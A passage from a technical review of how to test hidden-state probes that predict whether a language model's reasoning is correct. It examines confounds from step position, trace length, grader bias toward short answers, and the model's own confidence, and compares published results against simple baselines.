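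David also compared the probe with next-token entropy and prefix length, which together reached at most 0.59. This baseline is easy to beat because prefix length is the same for every trace at a fixed cut.

Reading at a fixed token count excludes traces that end sooner. David's sample shrank from 1,500 traces at 4 tokens to 566 at 512. The excluded traces were mostly on easier problems, so the remaining ones were on harder problems and more often wrong. A curve of AUROC against prefix length therefore uses a different set of problems at each point. David attributes the probe's decline at long prefixes to this change in the sample. Within the easy and hard groups, accuracy stayed nearly constant across prefixes.

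A fixed cohort avoids this effect. The researcher keeps only the traces that reach the longest prefix of interest and scores the probe on that same set at every shorter prefix. When David restricted the test to long traces, the AUROC at early prefixes stayed above 0.84, so the early signal doesn't depend on traces that finish quickly. However, results from a fixed cohort apply only to long traces. In the worked example, no correct trace reaches step 5, so a researcher would have to use a cohort that reaches step 4.

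The token limit may also confound David's results at late prefixes. Generation stopped at 512 new tokens, so the 566 traces with a 512th token either ended exactly there or were cut off. Most were probably cut off, and David does not state how they were labeled. The success rates imply only about 620 wrong answers in the whole set, so if the unfinished traces counted as wrong, most of the wrong answers could be traces that ran out of tokens.

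### Finding the step where a trace fails

Position can also look like skill when a probe has to find where the reasoning went wrong. Subhnil and colleagues defined that point with rollouts, which are fresh continuations sampled from a prefix. At about every second step of a trace, they measured the share of rollouts that reached the right answer. This share estimates V_t, the chance of success from step t. They then took the best chance available at that step or any later one,

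V*_t = max V_s over all s ≥ t,

and defined the fatal step as the first at which V*_t is 0.1 or less. The maximum is there because a model can make a mistake, look lost for a while and then recover. The threshold is high enough that one lucky success in 16 rollouts doesn't make a prefix count as recoverable.

Fatal steps tend to come late. The median was 70% of the way through the trace for the 4-billion-parameter model and 75% for the 8-billion one. This suggests a very simple competitor, which they call the length rule. For a trace with L steps, it guesses step

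round(f · (L − 1)),

where f is a single number fitted on other problems. It uses no hidden states and no text. A guess scores a hit if it falls within two steps of the fatal one, which is generous for short traces: in a trace of ten steps, a window of five covers half of it.

At the smaller scale, the main competitor was a pointer probe, a small transformer that reads hidden states from the whole finished trace and was trained directly on the location of the fatal step. The only probe tested at the larger scale was a value probe, which estimates the success rate at each step and derives the fatal step from those estimates.

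| Test | Probe's hit rate | Length rule's hit rate | Runs in which the probe won |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4B, pointer probe, 2,289 traces | 0.463 | 0.469 | 0 of 10 |
| 4B, pointer probe, separate set of 818 traces | 0.429 | 0.446 | 0 of 5 |
| 8B, value probe, 2,805 to 2,918 traces per run | 0.429 | 0.503 | 0 of 5 |

The 0 of 10 result is not decisive, because all ten runs used the same test problems and the average gap of 0.006 has an interval from −0.026 to +0.014. The results suggest that a probe with access to hidden states from the entire trace did about as well as a rule with one adjustable number. At 8 billion parameters, the value probe was clearly worse than the rule.

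In each run, the pointer probe and the length rule disagreed on roughly a third of the traces, and each was right about equally often, so the probe hadn't simply copied the rule. With one of two ways of weighting a side task in training, an ensemble averaging five pointer probes also beat the rule by 0.026, with an interval from 0.002 to 0.050. With the other weighting, the ensemble's lead was 0.017 and the interval included zero.

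Subhnil and colleagues mainly blame label noise that arises because each success rate comes from only 4 to 16 rollouts. If one attempt in five succeeds from some prefix, eight independent attempts will all fail about 17% of the time, giving an estimated success rate of zero. In their own check, labels from 8 rollouts agreed with a more thorough reference 64% of the time, and labels from 16 rollouts agreed 75% of the time. Two of their collections also share 815 traces, 84 of which have a different failure type in each collection.

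Noise like this lowers every method's score and narrows real differences between methods, so the reply is consistent with the results. But the reply can't show that a signal exists. The only direct evidence of one in the localisation tests is the ensemble's lead, which is small and depends on a training choice.

Subhnil and colleagues also tried a score that needs no training, the distance between each step's hidden state and the states of correct traces of the same problem. Its AUROC for picking out the fatal step was 0.55 or 0.56 in every collection. Relative position alone, t/(L − 1) for step t, reached an AUROC between 0.63 and 0.74.

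Failure may be easier to detect under a different definition. *Where Does Reasoning Break?* (2026) looks for the first step that annotations mark as wrong, and 83.9% of these steps fell outside the normal range for correct steps in a projection of the hidden states. A model can recover from a wrong step, though, so the first error and the fatal step may be far apart.

### Classifiers that see only position

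The most direct control is to train a classifier on position alone, with the same labels and the same split by question. Jeong, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Beneath the Surface of Chains-of-Thought*, did this for a related task. They tested whether hidden states show which operation a passage of reasoning performs, such as recalling a formula, doing arithmetic or stating the final answer. They divided each trace into 50 equal intervals and represented each passage as a list of 50 zeros and ones marking the intervals it covers. They then trained a logistic regression to predict the operation from that list.

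Position helped identify operations, especially those with a regular place in the trace, like extracting facts from the question or giving the final answer. Averaged over eight operations, the position-only classifier's AUROC was between 0.708 and 0.751 in three models. The probe on hidden states scored between 0.895 and 0.937, and beat the position-only classifier for every operation in every model. This result is convincing for operations, but Jeong and colleagues trained their probes on traces with correct answers, so the comparison doesn't show how well position predicts correctness.

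In a correctness study, the position-only classifier should get the step number as a category, not just as a number, so that it can learn any relation between step and label. In the worked example, it would find the break after step 4 and reach 0.80. A probe on hidden states would have to beat 0.80 to show that it reads more than the step index. Without this baseline, a reader would probably compare the probe with 0.50.

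A stricter test compares a probe given only position with one given both position and the hidden states, to measure what the states add. *Tool-Call Dependency Structure is Linearly Decodable in LLM Agent Residual Streams* runs this test on both the trained network and the one with random weights. With position included, the trained network's hidden states gave an AUROC 0.131 higher than the random network's.

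Shuffling the labels among traces at each step can provide a similar baseline without a separate classifier. This keeps the share of traces labeled correct at each step but breaks any other link between state and label. In the worked example, steps 1 to 4 would still be half correct and steps 5 to 10 all wrong, so a probe trained on the shuffled labels could still score 0.80. Shuffling across all steps at once would lower the score to 0.50 and make the real probe look better than it is.

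### Comparing states at the same position

The other approach is to compare only states from similar positions. Jeong and colleagues sorted passages into five bands by their starting point as a fraction of the trace, then scored the probe inside each band without retraining it. The AUROC ranged from 0.916 to 0.973. The samples were small, with at most 20 passages per operation in a band, and four of the five bands had enough examples for only five of the eight operations. Even so, scores this high make it unlikely that position is the main explanation.

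Bands defined by fraction of the trace can fail badly for a correctness probe. In the worked example, the last fifth of the trace contains step 4 of the correct traces and steps 8 to 10 of the wrong ones, so a probe that reads the absolute step number would have an AUROC of 1 inside that band. Bands for correctness should therefore use the absolute step or token count. Even then, a probe that reads progress as a fraction can still tell correct traces from wrong ones, because the fraction depends on how long the trace will be. At step 3, for example, the correct traces are 75% complete and the wrong ones 30%.

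Splitting traces into position bands can also change the mix of questions in each band. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) measures how often an error in a written chain of reasoning carries through to the answer, depending on where the error occurs. Over all the data, the rate fell steadily with position, from 33.5% for early errors to 27.4% for middle ones and 22.5% for late ones. But among cases with three or four steps left, it no longer fell steadily, and was 29.4% for early errors, 23.1% for middle ones and 30.6% for late ones. The late cases in that group came disproportionately from short chains on a set of hard reasoning tasks, where 38.1% of errors carried through, compared with 4.8% on grade-school mathematics. A difference between position bands, or the lack of one, may therefore come from the questions in each band. Reporting how many traces from each dataset fall into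 each band shows how the mix differs.

The tightest comparison is between two positions in the same trace, because they share the same question and total length. Subhnil and colleagues used it to check whether their correctness probe responds to the fatal step. The predicted chance of a correct answer was lower at the fatal step than at the other steps of the same trace, by 0.021 at 4 billion parameters and 0.035 at 8 billion. This gap may reflect position instead, because fatal steps come late and predictions for failing traces may drift downwards over time regardless of the fatal step.

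They therefore repeated the comparison using only steps whose relative position was within 0.15 of the fatal one. The difference shrank to 0.002 for the 4-billion-parameter model, with an interval that included zero, and to 0.005 for the 8-billion-parameter model, with an interval that still excluded zero. The test used only 682 traces from the smaller model and 7,277 from the larger one, so the results don't show that the larger model's states are more informative. In both models, restricting the position of the comparison steps removed at least 85% of the apparent response to the fatal step.

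## Checking whether the probe reads trajectory length

Comparing states at the same step prevents a probe from using the step index, but traces still differ in total length, which predicts correctness by itself. A rule based on length did as well as trained probes at locating the step where a trace fails. It is also a strong baseline for the simpler task of predicting whether the final answer is right.

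### How well length alone predicts correctness

A length-only baseline needs no training. Each trace's score is its negative token count, so shorter traces rank as more likely to be correct.

Althoubi's *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* reports the length baseline for eight models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, which attempted every problem eight times. The AUROC of length was between 0.838 and 0.929 on MATH-500. Over all three open-ended mathematics benchmarks it ranged from 0.757 to 0.965, with the highest value from one model on AMC, a set of 83 competition problems. On two multiple-choice benchmarks it ranged from 0.521 to 0.798. These results aren't directly comparable with those of Zhang and colleagues' probes, which predicted whether intermediate answers were correct in other models, but a probe's score of 0.7 or 0.8 on mathematics means little without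 the length baseline for comparison.

Part of the result comes from attempts that never reach an answer, which tend to be the longest traces and are graded as wrong. In its reasoning mode, Qwen3-8B was marked wrong on 4.3% of its MATH-500 attempts and gave no answer on 0.45%, so about a tenth of its errors were missing answers. Even if these were all the longest traces, excluding them would lower the model's AUROC only from 0.868 to about 0.85. On the harder AIME problems, they made up 28% of its errors, so their effect could be much larger there.

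These scores compare attempts at different problems, so length may predict correctness mostly because hard problems take longer. The baseline also transfers badly. For each of the eight models, its AUROC was 0.079 to 0.220 lower on the other four benchmarks together than on MATH-500. A probe that relies on length would probably lose accuracy in the same way.

### Reasoning training or answer format

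Devic, Peale and colleagues (2025), in *Trace Length is a Simple Uncertainty Signal in Reasoning Models*, argue that training a model to reason creates the link between length and correctness. They compared six reasoning models trained from Qwen2.5 models with the originals on ten datasets. Length predicted correctness with an AUROC of 0.62 to 0.79 for the reasoning models and 0.56 to 0.60 for the originals. In the reasoning models, its AUROC was within 0.02 or 0.03 of that obtained by asking the model how confident it was. The effect remained after they controlled for problem difficulty and for a bias towards longer outputs in GRPO, a common reinforcement learning method for reasoning models.

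Althoubi found no such difference on MATH-500. The average AUROC of length was 0.872 for four reasoning models and 0.878 for four others, and Gemma-3-27B, which has had no reasoning training, had the highest score. Qwen3 models can answer with or without a reasoning phase, and switching it on raised the AUROC only from 0.838 to 0.868 at 8 billion parameters and from 0.854 to 0.865 at 32 billion. Althoubi had predicted in writing that reasoning would strengthen the link between length and correctness, and reported that the prediction had failed.

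Althoubi's explanation is the answer format. Devic and colleagues used knowledge and multiple-choice questions, where the length of a response varies little. In open-ended competition mathematics, length varies a great deal and follows difficulty. Lucky guesses also limit any score on multiple-choice questions, because nothing in the model's output separates a lucky guess from an unlucky one. Suppose a model knows the answer to a fraction K of the questions and guesses on the rest, with a chance c of being right. Its accuracy a is K + (1 − K)c, and the best possible AUROC is

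K/a + ½(1 − K)c/a.

Gemma-3-12B's accuracy was 0.386 on GPQA, a set of four-option, graduate-level science questions. That gives K = 0.18 and a ceiling of 0.735, so even a perfect confidence score would look mediocre there.

The format explanation fits the numbers but isn't the only possible one. All three of Althoubi's open-ended benchmarks are mathematics, so format and subject change together. Devic and colleagues also included free-response trivia questions, so multiple choice can't account for all of their lower scores. The scores may depend on how much length varies with difficulty, whatever the format. If so, the two results are compatible, because length can predict correctness without reasoning training, while training may create the link on questions that the original model answers briefly whether or not it knows the answer. *SELFDOUBT* (2026) also describes trace length as inconsistent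 across models, so a probe study needs to measure the length baseline on its own model and questions.

### Hedging words as a measure of length

A feature that appears to measure something else can predict correctness because it tracks length. Althoubi counted hedging expressions such as "maybe", "wait" and "perhaps" in Qwen3-8B's solutions to MATH-500. Fewer hedges predicted a correct answer with an AUROC of 0.807, but longer solutions contain more words of every kind. To correct for length, Althoubi ranked the solutions by hedge count and by length, fitted a line predicting the hedging rank from the length rank, and kept only the residuals. Their AUROC was 0.474, slightly worse than chance. A cruder correction, dividing the number of hedges by the length, gave an AUROC of 0.611.

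Devic and colleagues found that counting a few "forking" tokens, where the model's next-token probabilities are widely spread, predicts correctness about as well as length does. These tokens often coincide with words like "maybe" and "wait", and the group sees them as a key part of why length works. Althoubi sees the count as just another measure of length, citing Devic and colleagues' own finding that the count of the fifty highest-entropy tokens has a rank correlation above 0.8 with length. That correlation is consistent with both readings. Each "wait" may start another round of checking and so lengthen the trace, in which case subtracting length would remove a real sign of doubt.

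*Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist* (2026) gives some evidence that hedging is related to correctness even when length is held fixed. Its regressions also hold the model and the individual question fixed, so question difficulty can't explain the result on a set of abstract grid puzzles, where correct solutions had 0.44 fewer hedges per thousand characters than incorrect ones (interval 0.18 to 0.69). On a second task the difference was 0.82, but the interval was wide and included zero.

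Subtracting a length trend can also go wrong. For Gemma-3-12B, the correction moved the AUROC of the hedging count from 0.467 to 0.148. A score that far below chance is still highly predictive, because reversing it would give 0.852. One possible cause is ties: if most solutions contain no hedges, the remainder for each of them is a constant minus the fitted line, which ranks them purely by length. Althoubi does not test this explanation, but plotting the remainder against length would reveal the problem.

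### Labels that depend on length

The grader, as well as the model's behaviour, can create a relation between length and correctness. In *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models*, Santilli, Golinski and colleagues (2025) show that if a confidence score and the grader both depend on length, the AUROC partly measures how well the score predicts the grader's mistakes.

ROUGE-L, a common automatic grader, can mark a correct response wrong because it is long. It finds the longest sequence of words that the response and the reference answer share in the same order, then takes the harmonic mean of the fraction of the response and the fraction of the reference that the sequence covers. If the reference is one word and a response of n words contains it, the score is 2/(n + 1). Many studies count a response as correct if it scores at least 0.3. If the reference is "Paris",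 the response "Paris" scores 1 and passes, while "The capital of France is Paris" scores 0.29 and fails.

Suppose a model gives 100 correct answers, half of them one word long and half of them full sentences. If a ROUGE-L grader marks all 50 sentences wrong, length has an AUROC of 1.0 for detecting errors, even though there are none. Other confidence scores that fall with length, such as the total log-probability of a response, also appear to detect these errors. In Althoubi's summary of the results, token count is competitive with other confidence scores under ROUGE-L but ranks last under a grader that ignores length.

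An exact-match grader avoids this because it only compares the final answer with the reference, regardless of the response's length. Althoubi used exact matching throughout but notes one remaining problem. On multiple-choice questions, the Gemma models sometimes gave a computed value without an option letter, and the grader marked those responses wrong. They made up 7% of Gemma-3-12B's responses on GPQA and 5% on MMLU-Pro, where they were clearly longer than the rest (a correlation of 0.475). This makes length look more predictive of correctness on those benchmarks. It can't affect the open-ended benchmarks, which have no option letters.

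*The Illusion of Progress* (2025) tested methods for detecting false answers on three sets of factual questions, with two models of 7 and 8 billion parameters. To measure how much the choice of grader matters, it graded each answer with both ROUGE-L and GPT-4o-mini. On one dataset, the AUROC of perplexity, which measures how improbable the text was under the model, was 0.852 with ROUGE-L and 0.584 with GPT-4o-mini. Human raters agreed much more with GPT-4o-mini than with ROUGE-L, although many of the 200 answers they rated were chosen because the two graders disagreed. Simple statistics of answer length, such as the average over repeated answers, matched or beat semantic entropy, a well-known method that groups repeated answers by meaning and measures how widely they spread. The answers were short and involved no long reasoning, so the results are more useful as a warning about graders and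 baselines than as an estimate for reasoning traces.

### Removing the length trend from a score

Vashurin, Goloburda and colleagues (2025), in *UNCERTAINTY-LINE*, correct the confidence score itself. If u is a response's uncertainty score and L its length, they fit a straight line to u as a function of L and use

u − (a + bL),

where a and b are the fitted constants. This improved uncertainty scores on translation, summarisation and question answering. It also improved scores that researchers had already divided by length. Dividing a sum of token log-probabilities by the number of tokens stops it from growing automatically, but the average can still drift, for example if later tokens are easier to predict. Vashurin and colleagues warn that a straight line may not be enough for multi-step reasoning, and that is why Althoubi used ranks.

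A large comparison seems to provide contrary evidence. Agnimo, Korba and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?*, tested 46 uncertainty scores on four tasks with three older models, Mistral-7B and two sizes of Llama 2. They examined length on RAGTruth, where people had marked the parts of each response that the supplied documents did not support. They found no recurring dependence on length and concluded that length alone doesn't explain the performance of all the scores.

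Length mattered a great deal in their detailed results, though differently for each model. For the larger Llama model, the share of responses with an unsupported passage rose from 27% in the shortest fifth to 85% in the longest. Token count had an AUROC of 0.75, higher than any of the uncertainty scores, but only 0.54 to 0.57 on average within a fifth. Two scores based on token probabilities stayed informative in every length group for Mistral, with AUROCs of 0.64 to 0.75, but fell to chance or below for both Llama models. Because the models showed no common pattern, each one needs its own check.

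The label in that test is also biased towards short responses, even if the annotators made no mistakes, because a response counts as faulty if any part of it is unsupported. If each sentence independently has a 5% chance of being unsupported, a response of 5 sentences is faulty 23% of the time and one of 20 sentences 64% of the time. Labelling a reasoning trace as bad when any step contains an error would build in the same relation between length and label, but labelling it only by its final answer would not.

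### Signals from the movement of hidden states

Length can also enter through the formula for a signal. Vilas, Yousefi and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing the Traces*, predict correctness from how far hidden states move during a trace, without training a probe. They divide the trace into N segments of 500 tokens and average the hidden states in each, giving h₁ to h_N. They then compute three signals at every layer and average them over the layers:

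- net change, the distance from h₁ to h_N divided by N
- cumulative change, the sum of the distances between successive segments
- aligned change, the average cosine between each step from one segment to the next and the overall movement from h₁ to h_N.

The average AUROCs were 0.71, 0.74 and 0.73 across three benchmarks and three models with about 14 billion parameters. Correct traces had more net change, less cumulative change and more aligned change. Vilas and colleagues conclude that successful reasoning moves more directly towards its end state.

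The same pattern would appear if the hidden states moved at random and wrong traces were simply longer. Suppose every step has length 1 and is at right angles to all the others, which is roughly how random steps behave in a space with thousands of dimensions. The overall movement then has length √(N − 1), and the three signals depend only on N:

| Signal | Formula for random steps | 5 segments | 17 segments |
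|---|---|---|---|
| Net change | √(N − 1)/N | 0.40 | 0.24 |
| Cumulative change | N − 1 | 4 | 16 |
| Aligned change | 1/√(N − 1) | 0.50 | 0.25 |

All three would favour the shorter trace, in the same directions that Vilas and colleagues found. They divide net change by N to control for length, but in the example this makes the problem worse. Real hidden states don't move purely at random, so the signals may well contain more than length. Showing that would require the AUROC of N on the same traces, but in the main text they compare the signals only with signals across layers and with the model's output probabilities.

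Vilas and colleagues do compare their method with length in another test, where the model answers each problem five times. Choosing the shortest answer was 1.4 points less accurate on average than a majority vote, and they take this as evidence that length is unreliable. However, they tested their own signals by accepting the first answer above a tuned threshold and otherwise falling back on a majority vote, while the test of length had no threshold or fallback. The results for length also ranged from 10 points below the vote to 10 points above it, and both extremes came from AIME, where 10 points is three problems.

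Their test on partial traces is better evidence. After 4,000 tokens, every trace still running has eight segments, so N can't separate correct traces from wrong ones. Net and cumulative change still had AUROCs above 0.6 within the first 4,000 tokens. A classifier that used these signals after 2,000 tokens to choose one of five attempts did between 1.3 points worse and 6.7 points better than a majority vote of all five finished attempts. The number of tokens so far can't explain that result, but the signals could still be predicting how long each attempt will be.

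### Anticipating length from a prefix

Cutting every trace at the same point does not rule out length as an explanation. When the probe reads a prefix, the model has not yet sampled the remaining tokens, but the earlier results on predicting remaining tokens showed that the hidden state can contain a forecast of how many there will be.

Even a rough forecast could produce a good correctness score. Suppose total length has an AUROC of 0.87, as it does for Qwen3-8B on MATH-500, and that the logarithms of the lengths follow a bell curve with the same spread for correct and incorrect traces. If a probe's forecast equals the true value plus unrelated noise, and the two correlate at 0.6 within each group, the forecast alone has an AUROC of

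Φ(0.6 × Φ⁻¹(0.87)) = 0.75,

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal curve. A correctness probe with this score after a few hundred tokens might be doing nothing but forecasting length.

A researcher can check whether a correctness probe relies on trajectory length by training a second probe on the same prefix states to predict the logarithm of the total length, then measuring how well its predictions alone rank correct answers above incorrect ones. If they do about as well as the correctness probe, anticipated length is enough to explain the result. Predicted length is a better control than actual length because a trace may end up long due to a mistake the model makes after the prefix. Comparing only traces with the same final length would therefore use information from after the prefix, and could remove or distort a real early signal.

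### Lengthening a trace without adding information

In *U-Space*, Braun, Loose and colleagues (2026) compared responses of similar length from three reasoning models on four benchmarks. They left out responses that were cut off or had no readable answer, and sorted the rest into ten groups by token count. The AUROC of length alone was 0.686 overall and 0.524 within the groups.

They also trained linear probes on the hidden state at the marker that ends the reasoning. On the benchmark used for training, the probes' AUROC dropped only slightly when responses of similar length were compared. The average fell from 0.810 to 0.771 for Gemma 4, and by a similar amount for the other two models. The drop could be much larger on a new benchmark. A Gemma 4 probe trained on trivia questions and tested on MMLU-Pro had an AUROC of 0.711 overall but 0.461 within length groups, so its apparent transfer seems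 to have come entirely from length. Each probe was trained on only 256 responses with a single random seed, so individual figures are noisy.

Comparisons within length groups are still observational. Two responses of equal length usually answer different questions and differ in many other ways, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of length on a score. Braun and colleagues tested that effect on 24 short factual questions, such as what colour snow is. They first had Gemma 4 answer with an empty reasoning section. Then they filled the section with a counting sequence, "1, 2, 3" and so on, at 100 different lengths up to 20,000 tokens, placed the same answer after it, and confirmed at every length that this answer was still the model's most likely continuation. The question, the answer and its correctness stayed the same, so the added tokens must have caused any change in a score.

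| Score | AUROC | AUROC within length groups | Effect of adding filler |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trace length | 0.686 | 0.524 | not tested, since it is the quantity varied |
| TokUR, a sum over tokens of how much small changes to the weights alter the predictions | 0.696 | 0.602 | rises |
| Average entropy of the next-token probabilities | 0.673 | 0.658 | falls towards the filler's value |
| Probability of the first token | 0.533 | 0.525 | almost none |
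| Expressed uncertainty, read from the hidden state at the end of reasoning | 0.710 | 0.669 | changes modestly, then levels off |

Average entropy shows why both tests are useful. It lost only 0.015 when Braun and colleagues compared responses of similar length, which suggests that it barely depends on length. But adding filler steadily lowered the average, because predictable tokens have low entropy. A model could therefore look more certain on this measure by writing more obvious text, without being any more likely to be right. The last score in the table comes from a single hidden state, so it has no sum or average for extra tokens to change.

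Braun and colleagues did not include trained correctness probes in the filler test, but the test would work on them. A researcher would insert the filler, read the state at the same marker and check whether the predicted chance of success changes. If it falls as the filler grows, the probe is responding to length or position, since nothing else about the attempt has changed. A steady prediction is weaker evidence that the probe doesn't use length, because counting doesn't resemble the rechecking and backtracking that make real traces long. A probe could be unaffected by a list of numbers and still rely on the kind of length that comes with a hard question.

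## Checking whether the probe reads the model's confidence

A probe can pass every check on step index and length and still do nothing more than measure how sure the model is. Confidence is easy to read from the last layer, because the model computes its next-token probabilities from that layer's hidden state h. If u_a and u_b are the rows of the output matrix for two tokens a and b, then

log p(a) − log p(b) = (u_a − u_b)·h.

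This is a weighted sum of the numbers in h, which is also what a linear probe computes. A correctness probe whose weights resembled u_a − u_b for "therefore" and "wait" might predict correctness quite well, but it would measure only whether the model is about to conclude or to reconsider.

Researchers use "confidence" for several measures, so comparing a probe with the model's confidence may not settle whether the probe relies on it. A probe can predict correctness better than one measure while still relying on another.

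### What counts as confidence

The simplest measure of confidence is token log-probability, which researchers sum or average over a trace, or take at the answer alone. It depends on wording as well as content. If a model splits its probability between "so" and "thus", both words get a low probability even when the answer is not uncertain. A model can also assign a probability close to 1 to the wrong product in a multiplication.

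Entropy measures how widely the model spreads its probability over all possible next tokens v:

H = −Σ p(v) log p(v).

Entropy is zero when one token has all the probability. It has the same weakness as log-probability, and what it indicates can change with the questions. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* reports that low entropy at the answer tokens had an AUROC of 0.389 for one 32-billion-parameter model on MATH-500 and 0.803 for the same model on AIME.

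A third measure, usually written P(True), is the probability the model assigns to "True" when asked whether its answer is correct. The model checks the answer with the same knowledge that produced it, so it can miss errors caused by a misconception.

Stated confidence, the number or phrase a model writes when asked how sure it is, depends heavily on how the question is put. Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026), in *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, asked five Qwen2.5 models for their confidence in three formats: a number from 0 to 100, one of five labels from "certain" to "no idea", and a choice between answering and passing, with a penalty for wrong answers. The rank correlations between formats were 0.13, −0.07 and 0.25. About 87% of the numerical replies were 90 or higher, and in over a quarter of those cases the model passed when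 allowed to.

Stated confidence can also look well calibrated without being informative. On 842 questions, Ghosh and colleagues found a calibration error of 0.033 for stated confidence, after rescaling it to match observed success rates, and 0.068 for agreement among sampled answers. But agreement had twice the resolution, which measures how far the success rate in each band of predictions lies from the overall average. Rescaled stated confidence stayed close to the average success rate, so its calibration error was low but it was a poor guide to which answers were right.

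Agreement is the share of sampled answers to a question that match. It was the strongest single signal in Althoubi's comparison, where the entropy of eight sampled answers, which is low when they agree, had an average AUROC between 0.83 and 0.88 for each of eight models. Agreement is misleading when a model repeats the same mistake, and reasoning makes that more likely. Two wrong answers from Qwen3-8B to the same MATH-500 problem matched 38% of the time without reasoning and 51% of the time with it. Althoubi also cites a study by Tan and colleagues, who drew fifteen answers per question. A measure of disagreement detected ordinary errors with an AUROC of 0.88, but its AUROC was only 0.46 for errors the model repeated in every answer.

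How much a model's sampled answers agree depends partly on the question, and a probe may be able to predict it before the model writes anything. Ghosh and colleagues trained probes on the last token of the prompt to predict whether ten sampled answers would disagree. On factual questions, the probes passed an AUROC of 0.65 within the first few layers. In 9 of 11 tests, however, a classifier using only the words of the question did at least as well as the probes at that depth.

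### A probe against fixed confidence scores

Yuan, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, argue that models detect their own reasoning errors while expressing confidence in the result. Their probe is a logistic regression on the hidden state at the last token of a finished solution. They trained it on solutions to 100 problems from MATH-500 and tested it on 200 others. The results for Qwen2.5-3B, a 3-billion-parameter model, were:

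| Method | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Probe on the last token | 0.953 |
| Agreement of five samples | 0.823 |
| P(True) | 0.721 |
| Log-probability of the whole trace | 0.676 |
| Stated confidence, from 1 to 5 | 0.674 |

On this test the probe far outperformed every confidence measure. But the test used Qwen2.5-3B, the model on which the probe did best. On the other four models with held-out results, the probe's AUROC was between 0.724 and 0.852, and Yuan and colleagues give no confidence baselines for those models.

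The comparison also favours the probe, because it was trained on 100 labelled solutions while the baselines are fixed formulas or questions put to the model. Adding the log-probabilities into a single total discards most of the information in the token probabilities. The result therefore shows that the probe beats simple summaries of confidence, but not whether it would beat a classifier trained on the same labels with the full sequence of token probabilities.

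The table also omits length. The settings list limits of 512 and 1,024 new tokens but not the share of traces that reached them. Solutions that ran out of tokens probably counted as wrong, and the probe reads the token where truncation would show.

The claim that models detect errors early relies on a second test. The probe had an AUROC of 0.787 using only the hidden state from the first reasoning step, while a classifier using the words of that step had 0.590. Yuan and colleagues call this difference a concealment gap. The probe's score comes from only 89 traces, though another table gives the sample as 200, and its interval is 0.634 to 0.840. The text classifier's score has no interval. If the classifier was tested on the same 89 traces and about half were wrong, the usual approximation gives an interval of about 0.47 to 0.71, which overlaps with the probe's.

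On those 89 traces, the probe's AUROC at the last token of the trace was 0.800, well below the 0.953 on the 200 problems. So the probe did almost as well at the first step as at the end of the solution on the same sample. That could mean that the model commits to a mistake immediately, or that most of the signal comes from the question. The text classifier saw the words of the step but not the question, so the gap between the classifier and the probe may partly reflect the probe's access to the question. In some of the models, the probe did separate right from wrong solutions to the same problem, so problem difficulty probably doesn't explain all of the signal.

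### Predicting correctness from confidence alone

Two studies show how much a trained classifier can get from confidence without seeing the text or the hidden states.

Liu, Liu and Ran (2026), in *Confidence Geometry Reveals Trace-Level Correctness in Large Language Model Reasoning*, turned each trace into a list of numbers, one per token:

c = −(1/20) Σ log P(j),

where P(j) is the probability of the j-th most likely next token and the sum runs over the top 20. This is high when the model is sure, which may seem backwards. If 20 tokens each have a probability of 0.05, c is 3.0. If one token has 0.999 and the other 19 share the remainder, their tiny probabilities raise c to about 9.4.

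They sampled 128 traces for each of 1,200 questions on three benchmarks, using a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model. They then trained a small convolutional network to predict correctness from this list alone. With the data split by question, the network separated correct from incorrect traces on all three benchmarks, and did better than a simple average of c over the end of the trace.

The study also gave the network only a 64-token window of each trace, and its AUC generally rose as the window moved closer to the end. Similarly, the last part of a trace was generally more informative than a first part of the same length. Each comparison used equal numbers of tokens, so the advantage didn't come from seeing more of them. However, the end of a trace usually contains the final answer, so the late signal may partly reflect how firmly the model states a conclusion it has already reached.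 Most correctness probes also read hidden states near the end, where confidence is most informative and so most likely to explain their scores.

Liu and colleagues control the question split and the window size, but not question difficulty, since the AUC pools traces from different questions. Weighting each vote by the network's score raised accuracy by only 0.3 to 0.7 percentage points over a plain majority vote, or at most about two of the 300 test questions.

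Grünefeld, Højer and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Uncertainty in Language Model "Reasoning"*, used a simpler classifier on five models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters. At every token they measured three kinds of uncertainty: entropy; p(1 − p), where p is the probability of the chosen token; and a gradient-based estimate of how much the probability would change if the model's weights were slightly different. They measured each for the next token and again for the answer the model eventually gave. They then summarized each of the six resulting curves with five numbers: its average in the early, middle and late parts of the trace, its slope, and how closely it followed a straight line.

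A logistic regression on these 30 numbers had an AUROC between 0.727 and 0.807 on GSM8K, and between 0.519 and 0.799 on ProntoQA, a set of logic problems. An existing confidence score, which measures how far each token's distribution is from uniform and averages this over the trace, was at chance on GSM8K for Llama-3.1-8B, with an AUROC of 0.491. On the same model, the logistic regression reached 0.783, compared with 0.702 for an earlier method that examines the model's internal computation.

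If that earlier method were compared only with the average score, the model's internals would appear to contain a great deal of information that its confidence does not. The better confidence baseline reverses this conclusion, which is a good reason to train the confidence baseline on the same labels as the probe. Output probabilities alone can provide most of the performance, since classifiers using only one kind of uncertainty, either entropy or p(1 − p), reached up to 0.78.

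Grünefeld and colleagues also report an AUROC of up to 0.801 from the first 300 tokens, and suggest that the method could detect failures early. But solutions to grade-school problems are often shorter than 300 tokens. In Kirin's GSM8K test, about 60% of Ouro's answers were finished and correct within 224 tokens. For some of the models, the first 300 tokens may cover most or all of the solution.

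The study used only one trace per question, so it can't separate the model's uncertainty on a particular trace from the difficulty of the question. It left out traces without a final answer, about 10% of those from the two reasoning models, which avoids counting unfinished traces as errors.

### Changing one value while the question stays the same

A more controlled comparison is to plant an error and measure which signals change. In *The Knowing-Saying Gap*, Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (2026) built 500 arithmetic problems of two to four steps. For each problem they wrote a contrastive pair, two versions of a conversation in which the first step already had an answer. The versions were identical except that one contained a wrong value, such as 37 instead of 36. Both have the same question, the same number of steps and almost the same words, so a probe can't tell them apart by question difficulty.

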